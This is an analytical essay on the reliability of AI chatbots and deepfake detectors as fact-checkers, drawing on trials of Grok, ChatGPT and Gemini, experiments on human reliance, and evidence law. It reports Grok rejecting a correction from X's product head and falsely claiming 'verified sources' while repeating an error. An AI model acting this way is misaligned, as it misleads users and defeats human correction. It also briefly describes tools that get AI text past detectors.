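Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of Grok's answers accepted that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. About 3 percent more placed the damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and denied it within the same minute. It also reported seeing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

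So a user who read only the answer to their own question had about a one in three chance of being misled. Someone who also read Grok's answers to other people could have discovered that it was unreliable here. If the answers varied independently, any ten of them had about a 98 percent chance of including a contradiction. A person who asks an assistant in a private chat can't see such contradictions unless they ask again.

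Grok's answers improved after X users attached a Community Note to the post, though it still sometimes called the video real. It began citing the note within about a minute of the note's first known appearance, and cited it 67 times when saying that the video was fake. In those answers, Grok was mostly passing on what people had found out.

Grok also sometimes replied that it couldn't verify a claim. It did so consistently in more than 170 answers that DFRLab examined about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel.

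### New footage and settled claims

In February 2026 Full Fact began a trial of Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini. Its reporters asked each assistant a neutrally worded question about a claim shortly before publishing a fact-check of it, then asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. Grok was involved in 23 of the 33. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini all treated a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. All three answered correctly once the fact-check was online.

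Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. It also mostly investigates claims that turn out to be false or misleading, so the trial shows little about how often assistants reject true claims.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the API, which differs from what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and had given the models links to posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. Both points are reasonable. A model that can't open a link may be guessing what the picture shows, although it ought to reply that it can't see it. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models. Two of the three were outdated, but Gemini 3.1 Pro belonged to Google's latest generation and also made mistakes. Google added that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. This is weaker evidence than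 it sounds, because Full Fact's articles were online by then, and in the trial, assistants had often corrected themselves after reading them.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict how the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated more than 6,000 political claims, on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each rating. F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives a rating with the share of claims with that PolitiFact rating that it labels correctly. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.17 if all the ratings are equally common.

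On their own, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions built to reason at length scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately and Google's very little. But when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. They conclude that the models are limited by their access to the right information, not by how they reason about it.

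The result is narrower than this conclusion. The summaries came from the organisation whose ratings served as the answer key, so the models mainly had to find and repeat a verdict people had already reached. The experiment doesn't show that the models could have reached it from raw evidence. The low scores without the summaries may also understate the models' ability, since answering "Mostly True" for a claim rated "True" counted as an error.

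During the 2026 war Grok often relied on human fact-checkers in this way. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts Grok's mentions of Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. There were 3 on the day before the war, 147 on its first day and 560 by the ceasefire on 8 April, in 17 languages. Factnameh had traced key footage of the strike on the school in Minab, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings. But good evidence online wasn't always enough. RTÉ mentions an answer in which Grok attributed footage of the same strike to a 2021 attack on a school in Kabul.

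Grok may also be reducing the supply of evidence it depends on. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that X users wrote fewer Community Notes in the three months after Grok's arrival than expected from the earlier trend. If people ask Grok instead of writing notes, Grok will have fewer notes to cite.

Assistants do much better on news that journalists have already covered. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several models for two weeks on new factual questions about current events. The models answered 88.1 percent correctly on average, and the best reached about 95 percent. The paper warns that a system that fails 5 percent of the time encourages people to rely on it in a way that a less accurate system would not.

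False stories are harder, even when they are months old. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. The chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time, and they left the falsehood unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. Because all the stories were false, a chatbot that rejected everything would have scored 100 percent.

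More recent models still make many mistakes of detail. *NewsBench* (2026) put 3,135 prompts about the news to four models with web search. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave a factually accurate response 91.1 percent of the time. Grok 4.3, the model that X's users can most easily ask, came last at 57.1 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one false claim in about a quarter of its responses, and Claude Opus 4.7 in a little over 40 percent. *NewsBench* counts a response as inaccurate if it contains a single false detail, whereas NPR judged the gist, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-5.5 version dates from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

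An AI model's answer to a question can change even when the facts are settled. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Most of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But the models sometimes presented outdated rules as current, or described the rules in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

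An assistant's reliability seems to depend mostly on whether someone with good evidence has already published an answer where the assistant will find it. This is usually true for old myths but not for a video posted ten minutes ago. Users can often tell whether reporters have had time to look into a claim, which makes an assistant's reliability somewhat easier to judge than a deepfake detector's. A detector's reliability depends on which program made the fake, and users rarely know that.

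### Can a chatbot give its word?

Suppose a neighbour tells me that the bridge is closed. According to the *assurance view* of testimony, which the philosopher Richard Moran and others defend, she gives me evidence and also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says, which is part of my reason to believe her. I can ask how she knows, and blame her if she was careless. If I had only overheard her muttering about the bridge, she wouldn't have given me her word, even though my evidence might have been equally good.

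It is disputed whether a chatbot can give anyone its word, though Grok uses the words a person would use to do so. In August 2025, people asked it about a photograph of a malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza, and it wrongly identified her as a Yemeni child photographed in 2018. When challenged, it replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources". It repeated the wrong answer the next day. By then people had publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing the genuine picture. Grok had nothing at stake in its answer, whereas a journalist who made the same mistake would have risked their reputation.

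When the Indian fact-checking site Alt News asked Grok whether it was dependable for fact-checks, Grok answered that it was not a fully dependable source on its own. This warning is a good reason for general caution, but it applies equally to right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart.

A defender of the assurance view could say that the company vouches for its chatbot's answers, as a newspaper vouches for an unsigned article. Companies currently do this only in part. OpenAI and Google answered Full Fact's questions, and Google told NPR that it had updated some of the responses NPR criticised. X didn't reply to Full Fact or RTÉ. A newspaper is also expected to tell its readers when it makes a mistake. When Grok described a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv, somebody later deleted the reply, but the deletion didn't tell people who had already believed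 it that it was wrong.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey disagrees with the assurance view and thinks warrant depends on whether the statement is reliable. She imagines a schoolteacher who privately believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately because it is in the curriculum. The teacher's pupils can still learn about evolution from her. If so, Grok's lack of belief or sincerity needn't prevent people from learning from its answers.

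Lackey also points out that someone who eavesdrops on a conversation can have as much reason to believe the speaker as the person spoken to, although the speaker has promised the eavesdropper nothing. Similarly, Grok's answers are public, and a stranger who reads one has the same evidence as the user who asked. The assurance view may explain why we resent a careless neighbour, but it doesn't explain why a promise from an unreliable speaker should make a belief more likely to be true.

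Even so, Lackey thinks that a source's reliability isn't enough, and that a hearer also needs some positive reason to think the source is reliable. In another of her examples, a man finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by an alien, and believes what it says. The diary happens to be reliable, but the man has no idea whether aliens tend to be honest, or even whether they use the words as we do, so it is irrational for him to believe it.

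Reid based default trust in what people say on their general honesty. Fluent answers like Grok's invite the same trust. But Grok's answers were equally fluent when it confirmed the damage to the airport and when it denied the damage, so their fluency is no reason to believe them.

### Informants and mere sources

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes an *informant*, who tells us things, from a mere *source of information*, which we can use to work things out. A visitor who says it is raining is an informant, while the visitor's wet umbrella is a mere source. Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote *Against Gullibility*) uses the distinction to explain how we can wrong people by treating them as mere sources when they are trying to tell us something.

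Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, argues that most people treat chatbots as informants. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. His main subject is what AI systems write about their own inner states, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly, but the argument also applies to fact-checking. On one account of assertion that he cites, anyone who asserts something commits to giving reasons when challenged, changing their mind when shown to be wrong, and staying consistent.

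Grok's record on these commitments is mixed. In March 2026 it misidentified a genuine video of burning drainage canals in Tehran as footage of a 2017 Californian wildfire. Users showed it the Californian footage for comparison, and X's head of product, Nikita Bier, told it to revise its answer in light of a Community Note. Grok replied that it had checked the sources again and that the clip still matched the wildfire. It gave reasons, but they were bad, and the correction had no effect. Its answers about the airport were also inconsistent. However, it often changed its answer after Full Fact published a fact-check.

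Petruzella's observation about how people behave doesn't establish that a chatbot is an informant, since people also plead with cars that won't start. But arguing with a chatbot can be useful even if it can't take responsibility for anything. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that he usually gets a better response if he asks a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it. A challenge like this works as a second measurement, and it is informative only if the assistant is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. An assistant that never changes its answer fails this test, and so does one that agrees with whatever the user suggests.

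### What citations add

A user who reads the fact-check Grok cites no longer has to take Grok's word, so citations can make it less important whether a chatbot testifies. They also make it easier to meet Hardwig's requirement that the chain of authority end with someone who has the evidence, since the user can see who that is.

A citation gives users much less reason to trust an answer if they don't open it. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis who found that the cited sources didn't support about 1 in 9 of the claims in Google's AI search summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a few were fabricated. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, one version of Gemini correctly replied that there were no such reports, but then claimed that the King had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles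 as support. A user who saw the links without opening them would have been more confident for no good reason.

Precise details can be just as misleading. ChatGPT wrongly told Full Fact that the video of the Glasgow fire matched footage the Israeli outlet N12 had posted on 26 October 2024 of a residential building on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. The user could at least have looked for N12's footage and compared the two, whereas a vaguer answer would have been harder to refute.

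A genuine source can also support only part of the answer. DFRLab found that Grok had accepted another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, on the basis of accurate reports by outlets such as CNN and CBS News that missiles had hit Israel. Those reports gave no assurance that the video showed the strikes. Similarly, if an assistant cites a newspaper report that the minister in the woman's clip has resigned, she has good evidence of the resignation but hardly any that the clip is genuine.

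Most of Grok's answers don't give users even this chance to check. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4 percent named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred only to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict without any evidence.

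## Experiments on whether people follow AI verdicts only when they are right

A user who gets an answer without evidence can only accept or reject it. Researchers call reliance *appropriate* when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice, which is different from how often they follow advice. Suppose an assistant judges whether 100 pictures are real or fake and gets 80 right. Ann and Ben each accept 80 of its verdicts and believe the opposite of the other 20.

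| User | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts accepted (of 20) | Pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 64 | 16 | 68 |
| Ben | 76 | 4 | 92 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |

Ann accepts 80 percent of the right verdicts and 80 percent of the wrong ones, so she doesn't discriminate between them. She would make fewer mistakes if she accepted every verdict. Ben usually notices when the assistant is wrong. A study that recorded only how often Ann and Ben followed the assistant would find no difference between them.

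### ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) report an early experiment with ChatGPT 3.5 in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, published in the journal PNAS in 2024. They showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. One group said which headlines they believed, and another said which they would share. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks written by people, some also saw ChatGPT's, and some could click a button to see ChatGPT's.

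| Headlines | ChatGPT: "true" | ChatGPT: unsure | ChatGPT: "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points among people who had to see them, a change that could be due to chance. But belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it expressed uncertainty about rose by 9 points. These six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop.

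These participants weren't necessarily unreasonable. ChatGPT was 4.5 times as likely to say "false" about a false headline as about a true one, so its "false" was a good reason to believe a headline less. It was also 6.5 times as likely to be unsure about a true headline as about a false one, so for these 40 headlines "unsure" was evidence of truth, though participants couldn't have known that. The 18 correct verdicts of "false" had no clear effect on belief, which looks worse, but perhaps most people already doubted those headlines.

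Human fact-checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of those. The experiment may therefore be better evidence that ChatGPT 3.5 was a poor fact-checker than that people respond badly to AI. People who chose to click the button were 29 points more likely to believe the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false, but they may have clicked because they already found those headlines interesting or plausible.

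### A more accurate fact-checker

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) used a much better assistant, a version of GPT-5.1 that searched the web and cited fact-checking sites where it could. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines on a five-point scale, asked the assistant about each one, and rated their trust again. The assistant's verdicts were right between 80 and 91 percent of the time, depending on the study, the version of the assistant and the kind of headline.

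| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When the assistant called a headline false, trust in it fell at least as much if the verdict was wrong as if it was right, partly because people trusted true headlines more to begin with and their trust had further to fall. People resisted the assistant's mistakes somewhat better when it called a headline true. Trust in false headlines rose half as much as trust in true ones in the first study, and a quarter as much in the second, even though it had more room to rise. People may have recognised some of the falsehoods, or the assistant may have argued for them less convincingly.

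Everyone in these studies used an assistant, so some of the change may come from thinking about a headline twice. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) included a control group, and its results suggest that this effect is small. People's ratings moved 0.35 points towards the truth when an AI replied to them and 0.1 points when it didn't.

He and colleagues also tested two versions of their assistant, one using left-leaning news sources and the other right-leaning ones. The political slant made little difference to how much people followed the assistant. But Renault and colleagues found a partisan difference when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, so a company's name may matter more than the sources its assistant cites.

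### Real and synthetic faces

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with a prediction, supposedly from an AI or from other people, which the researchers had made wrong for half the faces. Participants in the AI group agreed, on average, with 30.5 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.9 of the 40 incorrect ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the advice strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

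The figures don't support this conclusion, because people can agree with advice without following it. In an earlier study, people without advice judged about 67 percent of faces correctly. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the predictions would still agree with about 27 of the correct ones and 13 of the incorrect ones. The advice therefore added about 4 agreements when it was right and 5 when it was wrong. Participants resembled Ann more than Ben, though the advice didn't sway them much. Their accuracy was 66 percent, almost the same as without advice. Those who said they had always used the predictions got 62 percent right, compared with 70 percent for those who said they hadn't used them.

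Telling people a detector's error rate may not help them judge when to follow it. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, told 390 people that one detector wrongly flagged 3 percent of real faces and another 30 percent. If both caught 60 percent of synthetic faces, a flag from the first would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and a flag from the second a ratio of only 2. But participants' trust averaged 3.75 for the first detector and 3.62 for the second on a seven-point scale, and they followed 59 percent of the first's flags and 53 percent of the second's. Participants who had first read about crimes committed with deepfakes followed the second detector's flags more often than the first's, at 63 and 57 percent.

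The researchers invented both detectors and wrote their verdicts, making half of them wrong. The claimed 3 percent error rate was therefore false, and participants lost nothing by giving it little weight. People who read an error rate on a company's website are in a similar position, because the figure is testimony that they have to assess.

Participants also accepted verdicts of "real" more often (67 to 74 percent of the time) than verdicts of "synthetic" (53 to 63 percent). With most detectors, the reverse would make more sense, because a flag is usually stronger evidence than the absence of one. But where fakes are rare, a verdict of "real" is more often correct because most items are real.

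### Explanations and stated confidence

Explanations don't seem to help people tell correct AI verdicts from incorrect ones either. *Understanding the Role of Visual Explanations in Human-AI Collaborations in Deepfake Image Detection* (2026) tested 381 UK residents. Visual explanations of a detector's verdicts increased people's accuracy and their trust in the detector, but people still often accepted its incorrect advice and rejected its correct advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but participants were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's prediction.

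An explanation can help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones only if the explanations for each differ noticeably. If an assistant writes equally persuasive reasons for both, the reasons have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning they give no evidence about whether a verdict is right. Explanations that people can check, like citations they can open, are more useful. The AI can also give reasons why it might be wrong, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes has reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments.

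An AI's stated confidence would help people decide when to follow its advice if it were calibrated and people responded to it sensibly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's stated certainty was high. But they were only slightly less confident when its advice was wrong than when it was right, at about 5.7 versus 5.8 on a seven-point scale.

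People also sometimes reject AI verdicts that are right. The psychology news site PsyPost describes an experiment in which 373 people read short statements along with an AI's judgement of whether each was a lie. Participants followed the AI more when researchers described it as 89 percent accurate rather than 54 percent. But they also wrongly rejected its confident accusations of lying, according to the paper's title, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025). It is often good to be reluctant to accuse a stranger of lying, but that reluctance isn't evidence that the stranger is honest.

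### Warnings that a video is fake

Even people who accept a correct verdict may not draw the right conclusion from it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a video of a fictional official admitting that he had taken a bribe. Some saw a deepfake and others a real recording of an actor. Before watching, participants received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that the video was a deepfake. The table gives the share who judged the official guilty because of what the video showed.

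| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

In a control version, where background noise drowned out the confession, only 10.4 percent judged him guilty. The specific warning therefore removed a little over half of the deepfake's influence. Some participants may have doubted the warning, but that can't fully explain the remaining influence. Across three experiments, 45 to 54 percent of people who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video to conclude that the person in it was guilty.

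A fake confession is not evidence of guilt or innocence, so these people should have gone back to whatever they would have believed without it. But the official was fictional, and some of them may have thought the video was meant to show what he had done in the story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule this out.

The right-hand column shows the harm a false flag can do. The specific warning was wrong about the real video, yet it lowered the share of people who judged the official guilty by 24 points. The general warning didn't make people more likely to think either video was fake, but it made them less willing to rely on either. Most people who called the deepfake fake after a specific warning pointed to flaws in the video, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. If people look for flaws because of a warning, the flaws they find aren't independent confirmation of it, especially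 since people also found "flaws" in the Netanyahu café video.

Labels on text can have even less effect. In an experiment that PsyPost reports, 92 percent of participants believed a label stating who or what had written a political message, but labelling it as AI-written didn't make it less persuasive. That may be reasonable, because an argument for a policy can be just as good if AI wrote it, unlike a confession, which is worthless if the person never made it.

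### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Participants in these experiments usually had little to go on except the verdict and their own impression of the item. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what else could help a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't use their own opinions on the subject, because they have none that they trust. Goldman thinks that Hardwig gives too little attention to the possibility that a novice could have good reasons to believe one expert over the other, even without understanding either expert's evidence. He lists five sources of such reasons:

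| Evidence | What the user of a detector can usually get |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | A score, sometimes with an explanation that is hard to assess |
| Agreement from other experts | Results from other detectors, which may share its mistakes |
| Appraisals by other experts | Independent tests, if they cover this version and kind of item |
| The experts' interests and biases | The name of the company that sells the detector |
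| Their track records | A few checks on items of known origin |

A novice who can't judge two experts' arguments directly may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other can't. Goldman considers this a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show that a speaker is well coached. AI assistants give smooth answers whether they are right or wrong, and most detectors can't answer objections at all.

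Interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This is a good reason to look for independent tests of a detector rather than rely on its maker's figures.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can judge them without knowing the right answers in advance, because some questions become easy later. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a user can write down a detector's verdicts and wait for a fact-checker or the original footage to settle them. But many items are never settled, and one person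 will rarely collect enough to measure a low error rate. A good independent test is therefore the most useful evidence an ordinary user can get.

Such a test can show that a detector is usually right about a kind of item, but not which of its verdicts are wrong. Other experts' appraisals, the maker's interests and the track record have the same limit, because they all concern the source. They could help Ann decide whether to rely on her assistant, but they couldn't help her tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones, as Ben does. Arguments and agreement concern the particular case, so they could help her do this if the assistant gave reasons she could check, or if a second tool made different mistakes.

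### Always following the better judge

Perhaps Ann doesn't need to tell a detector's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. If the detector is right 90 percent of the time and she is right 70 percent, she will make 10 mistakes in 100 items if she always accepts its verdict and 30 if she always trusts herself. Her disagreement with it is a poor guide to its mistakes. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 34 of the 100 items, and the detector will be right on 27 of those.

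Rejecting verdicts reduces errors only if more than half of the rejected verdicts are wrong. Ben met this condition, since 16 of the 20 verdicts he rejected were wrong, but only 4 of the 20 that Ann rejected were. A user who can't identify any group of verdicts that are mostly wrong therefore makes the fewest errors by always accepting the verdict.

People who don't defer to an accurate AI can make many more mistakes than they would by deferring. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), people who saw the verdicts of a detector that was 90 percent accurate judged only about 63 percent of the faces correctly. They apparently didn't know how accurate the detector was, so they had little reason to defer to it.

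A user with no skill at spotting fakes can sometimes identify a group of verdicts that are mostly wrong. When few essays are AI-written, most flags can be wrong even if the detector correctly classifies 95 percent of AI-written essays and 95 percent of human-written ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-written, a teacher who accepts all of this detector's verdicts makes 500 mistakes, while one who assumes that students wrote everything makes 100. These counts treat all mistakes as equally bad, but a false accusation may be much worse than a missed cheat.

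Deferring causes a further problem when many people defer to the same tool. If 1,000 people judge a genuine video independently and each has a 70 percent chance of being right, about 300 will call it fake and about 700 will be able to correct them. If they all defer to a detector that is wrong about the video, all 1,000 will call it fake and nobody will be able to correct them. This example exaggerates the contrast, because people's errors overlap too, but their judgements do contain information that detectors lack. Postiglione and colleagues found that combining people's verdicts with detectors' verdicts was more accurate than using either alone. To get this benefit, people have to make up their own minds before they see the detector's answer.

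If people always follow an assistant, whoever configures it gains a lot of influence. He et al. tested two versions of an assistant that differed only in their instructions and news sources, and both shifted people's trust when the assistant was wrong.

Attackers can make deference even more harmful by choosing fakes that the detector tends to miss. Suppose that 20 of every 100 items come from attackers who have found a kind of fake that it always misses. If the detector still judges 90 percent of the other 80 correctly, its overall accuracy falls from 90 to 72 percent, barely better than Ann's. This is a realistic danger, since the "humanizer" that Karr and colleagues tested got at least 96 percent of AI rewrites past two leading text detectors. The more people defer to a detector, the more an attacker gains by finding such a weakness, and people who accept every verdict won't notice when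 an attacker has found one.

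## Courts deciding whether to accept a machine's output

A court that wrongly believes a machine may send a person to prison, so courts have rules about who must show whether a machine is reliable. The party with the *burden of proof* on a question loses on it if neither side produces enough evidence. In English criminal trials, the burden is on whoever doubts a computer, while a proposed rule for US federal courts would put it on whoever relies on a machine's output.

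### The English presumption

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right" unless shown otherwise. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, traces the presumption to analogies with mechanical instruments. The presumption saves time because nobody has to prove in every trial that a clock, for example, was working.

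Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party who wanted to use a computer record to show first that the computer was reliable. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, wanted this changed. According to Law Gazette, cases could fail just because the evidence didn't meet the technical requirements. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section. The repeal took effect in 2000, and courts have presumed since then that computers work.

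Mason argues that the presumption should cover only the kinds of instrument that judges have recognised as generally trustworthy, and that it was never meant to admit all electronic evidence. Software often fails differently from a mechanical device. A slow clock is wrong all day, and many people notice. A program may handle millions of transactions correctly and still fail when two events happen in an unusual order, so its good overall record is weak evidence that it handled a disputed transaction correctly.

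### More than 900 convictions

The Post Office used a computer system called Horizon for its branches' accounts. If Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office could prosecute the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, which was faulty. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, and says that an Act of Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions on 24 May 2024. Some of the first convictions came before the repeal of section 69, so the presumption can't explain all of them.

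Horizon could have been right about nearly every branch and still wrong in most prosecutions. Suppose it covers 10,000 branches, reports a false shortfall at 50 of them in a year, and correctly reports thefts at another 30. It would be right about 99.5 percent of branches. But prosecutors look only at the 80 branches with a reported shortfall, and nobody stole anything at 50 of those, or 63 percent. The presumption is based on how well computers work in general, but courts mostly see cases where something seems to have gone wrong.

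The rise in convictions from about 8 a year to more than 50 was a warning sign. Either subpostmasters had become much less honest, the new system was catching thefts that older records had missed, or it was reporting thefts that never happened. The Post Office could have investigated which of these was true, but a court trying one subpostmaster saw only one branch's accounts and had no reason to notice the pattern.

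To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of a fault, such as error logs or a list of known bugs. The Post Office and its contractor, Fujitsu, controlled that evidence. Computer Weekly describes the burden as falling on the party without access to the system, with no similar responsibility on the other party to reveal possible faults. Most defendants were also not IT experts or forensic accountants, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out, so they might not have known which records to ask for. They could deny taking the money, but a denial was weak evidence because a guilty defendant could also make one.

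The Ministry of Justice instead blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and doubted that changing the presumption would prevent them, according to a statement quoted by BCS, the professional body for computing. This is partly right, since a prosecutor who hides known faults might also find a witness to swear that the system worked. But the burden of proof determines who benefits when evidence is missing. Under the presumption, the Post Office could win if nobody produced Horizon's error records, whereas their absence would have weakened its case if it had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable.

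### Reform in England so far

The ministry called for evidence on reform in January 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have required prosecutors to reasonably demonstrate that their hardware and software were reliable. Her revised version from March, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have accepted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, but they would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable.

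Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that the committee approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with interested members of the House of Lords. The committee had also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, was willing to try new procedural rules but complained that they would leave the presumption in place.

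Arbuthnot also pointed out that other countries are stricter. According to a letter the minister had sent him, France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said the criminal courts in all three countries had kept working. Chakrabarti's amendment would have reduced the extra work further, because most computer records are undisputed. But a defendant would still have needed grounds for a challenge, and Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could make their case without proper access to the system.

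Probable Futures, an academic project, suggests moving the burden to the prosecution and dividing software into three tiers. Courts would examine complex probabilistic systems most closely and regulated devices that follow fixed rules least closely. An AI detector would presumably belong in the strictest tier.

### What the American expert standard asks

US federal judges screen expert testimony before a jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements. They can be applied to a machine too:

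| The evidence must | What a court could ask about a deepfake detector |
|---|---|
| Help the judge or jury | Does it answer a question that matters in this case? |
| Rest on sufficient facts or data | Did the developers train it on recordings like this one? |
| Come from reliable principles and methods | How often is it wrong about items of known origin? |
| Reflect a reliable application to the case | Did the operator use the original file and the tested settings? |

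Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on AI, but it is unclear whether it applies to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a facial-recognition match presented by someone who only "pressed the button". Its proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025, as quoted by Law360, would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert if those requirements would apply to the same evidence from a witness. It would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments.

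In May 2026 the committee discussed a revised draft. The draft covers only AI, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have tested it, whether the result can be reproduced, and whether the opposing party has enough information about how the system works. If nobody can explain how the system reached a result, the judge should usually exclude that result, but an expert can overcome this with good evidence of a low error rate. So a court could accept a result from a well-tested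 detector whose workings nobody fully understands, as long as the test conditions resembled those of the case.

### Objections to Rule 707

The committee held two hearings, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) counts more than 70 written comments. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposed rule redundant. Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the Justice Department agreed that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and thought the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

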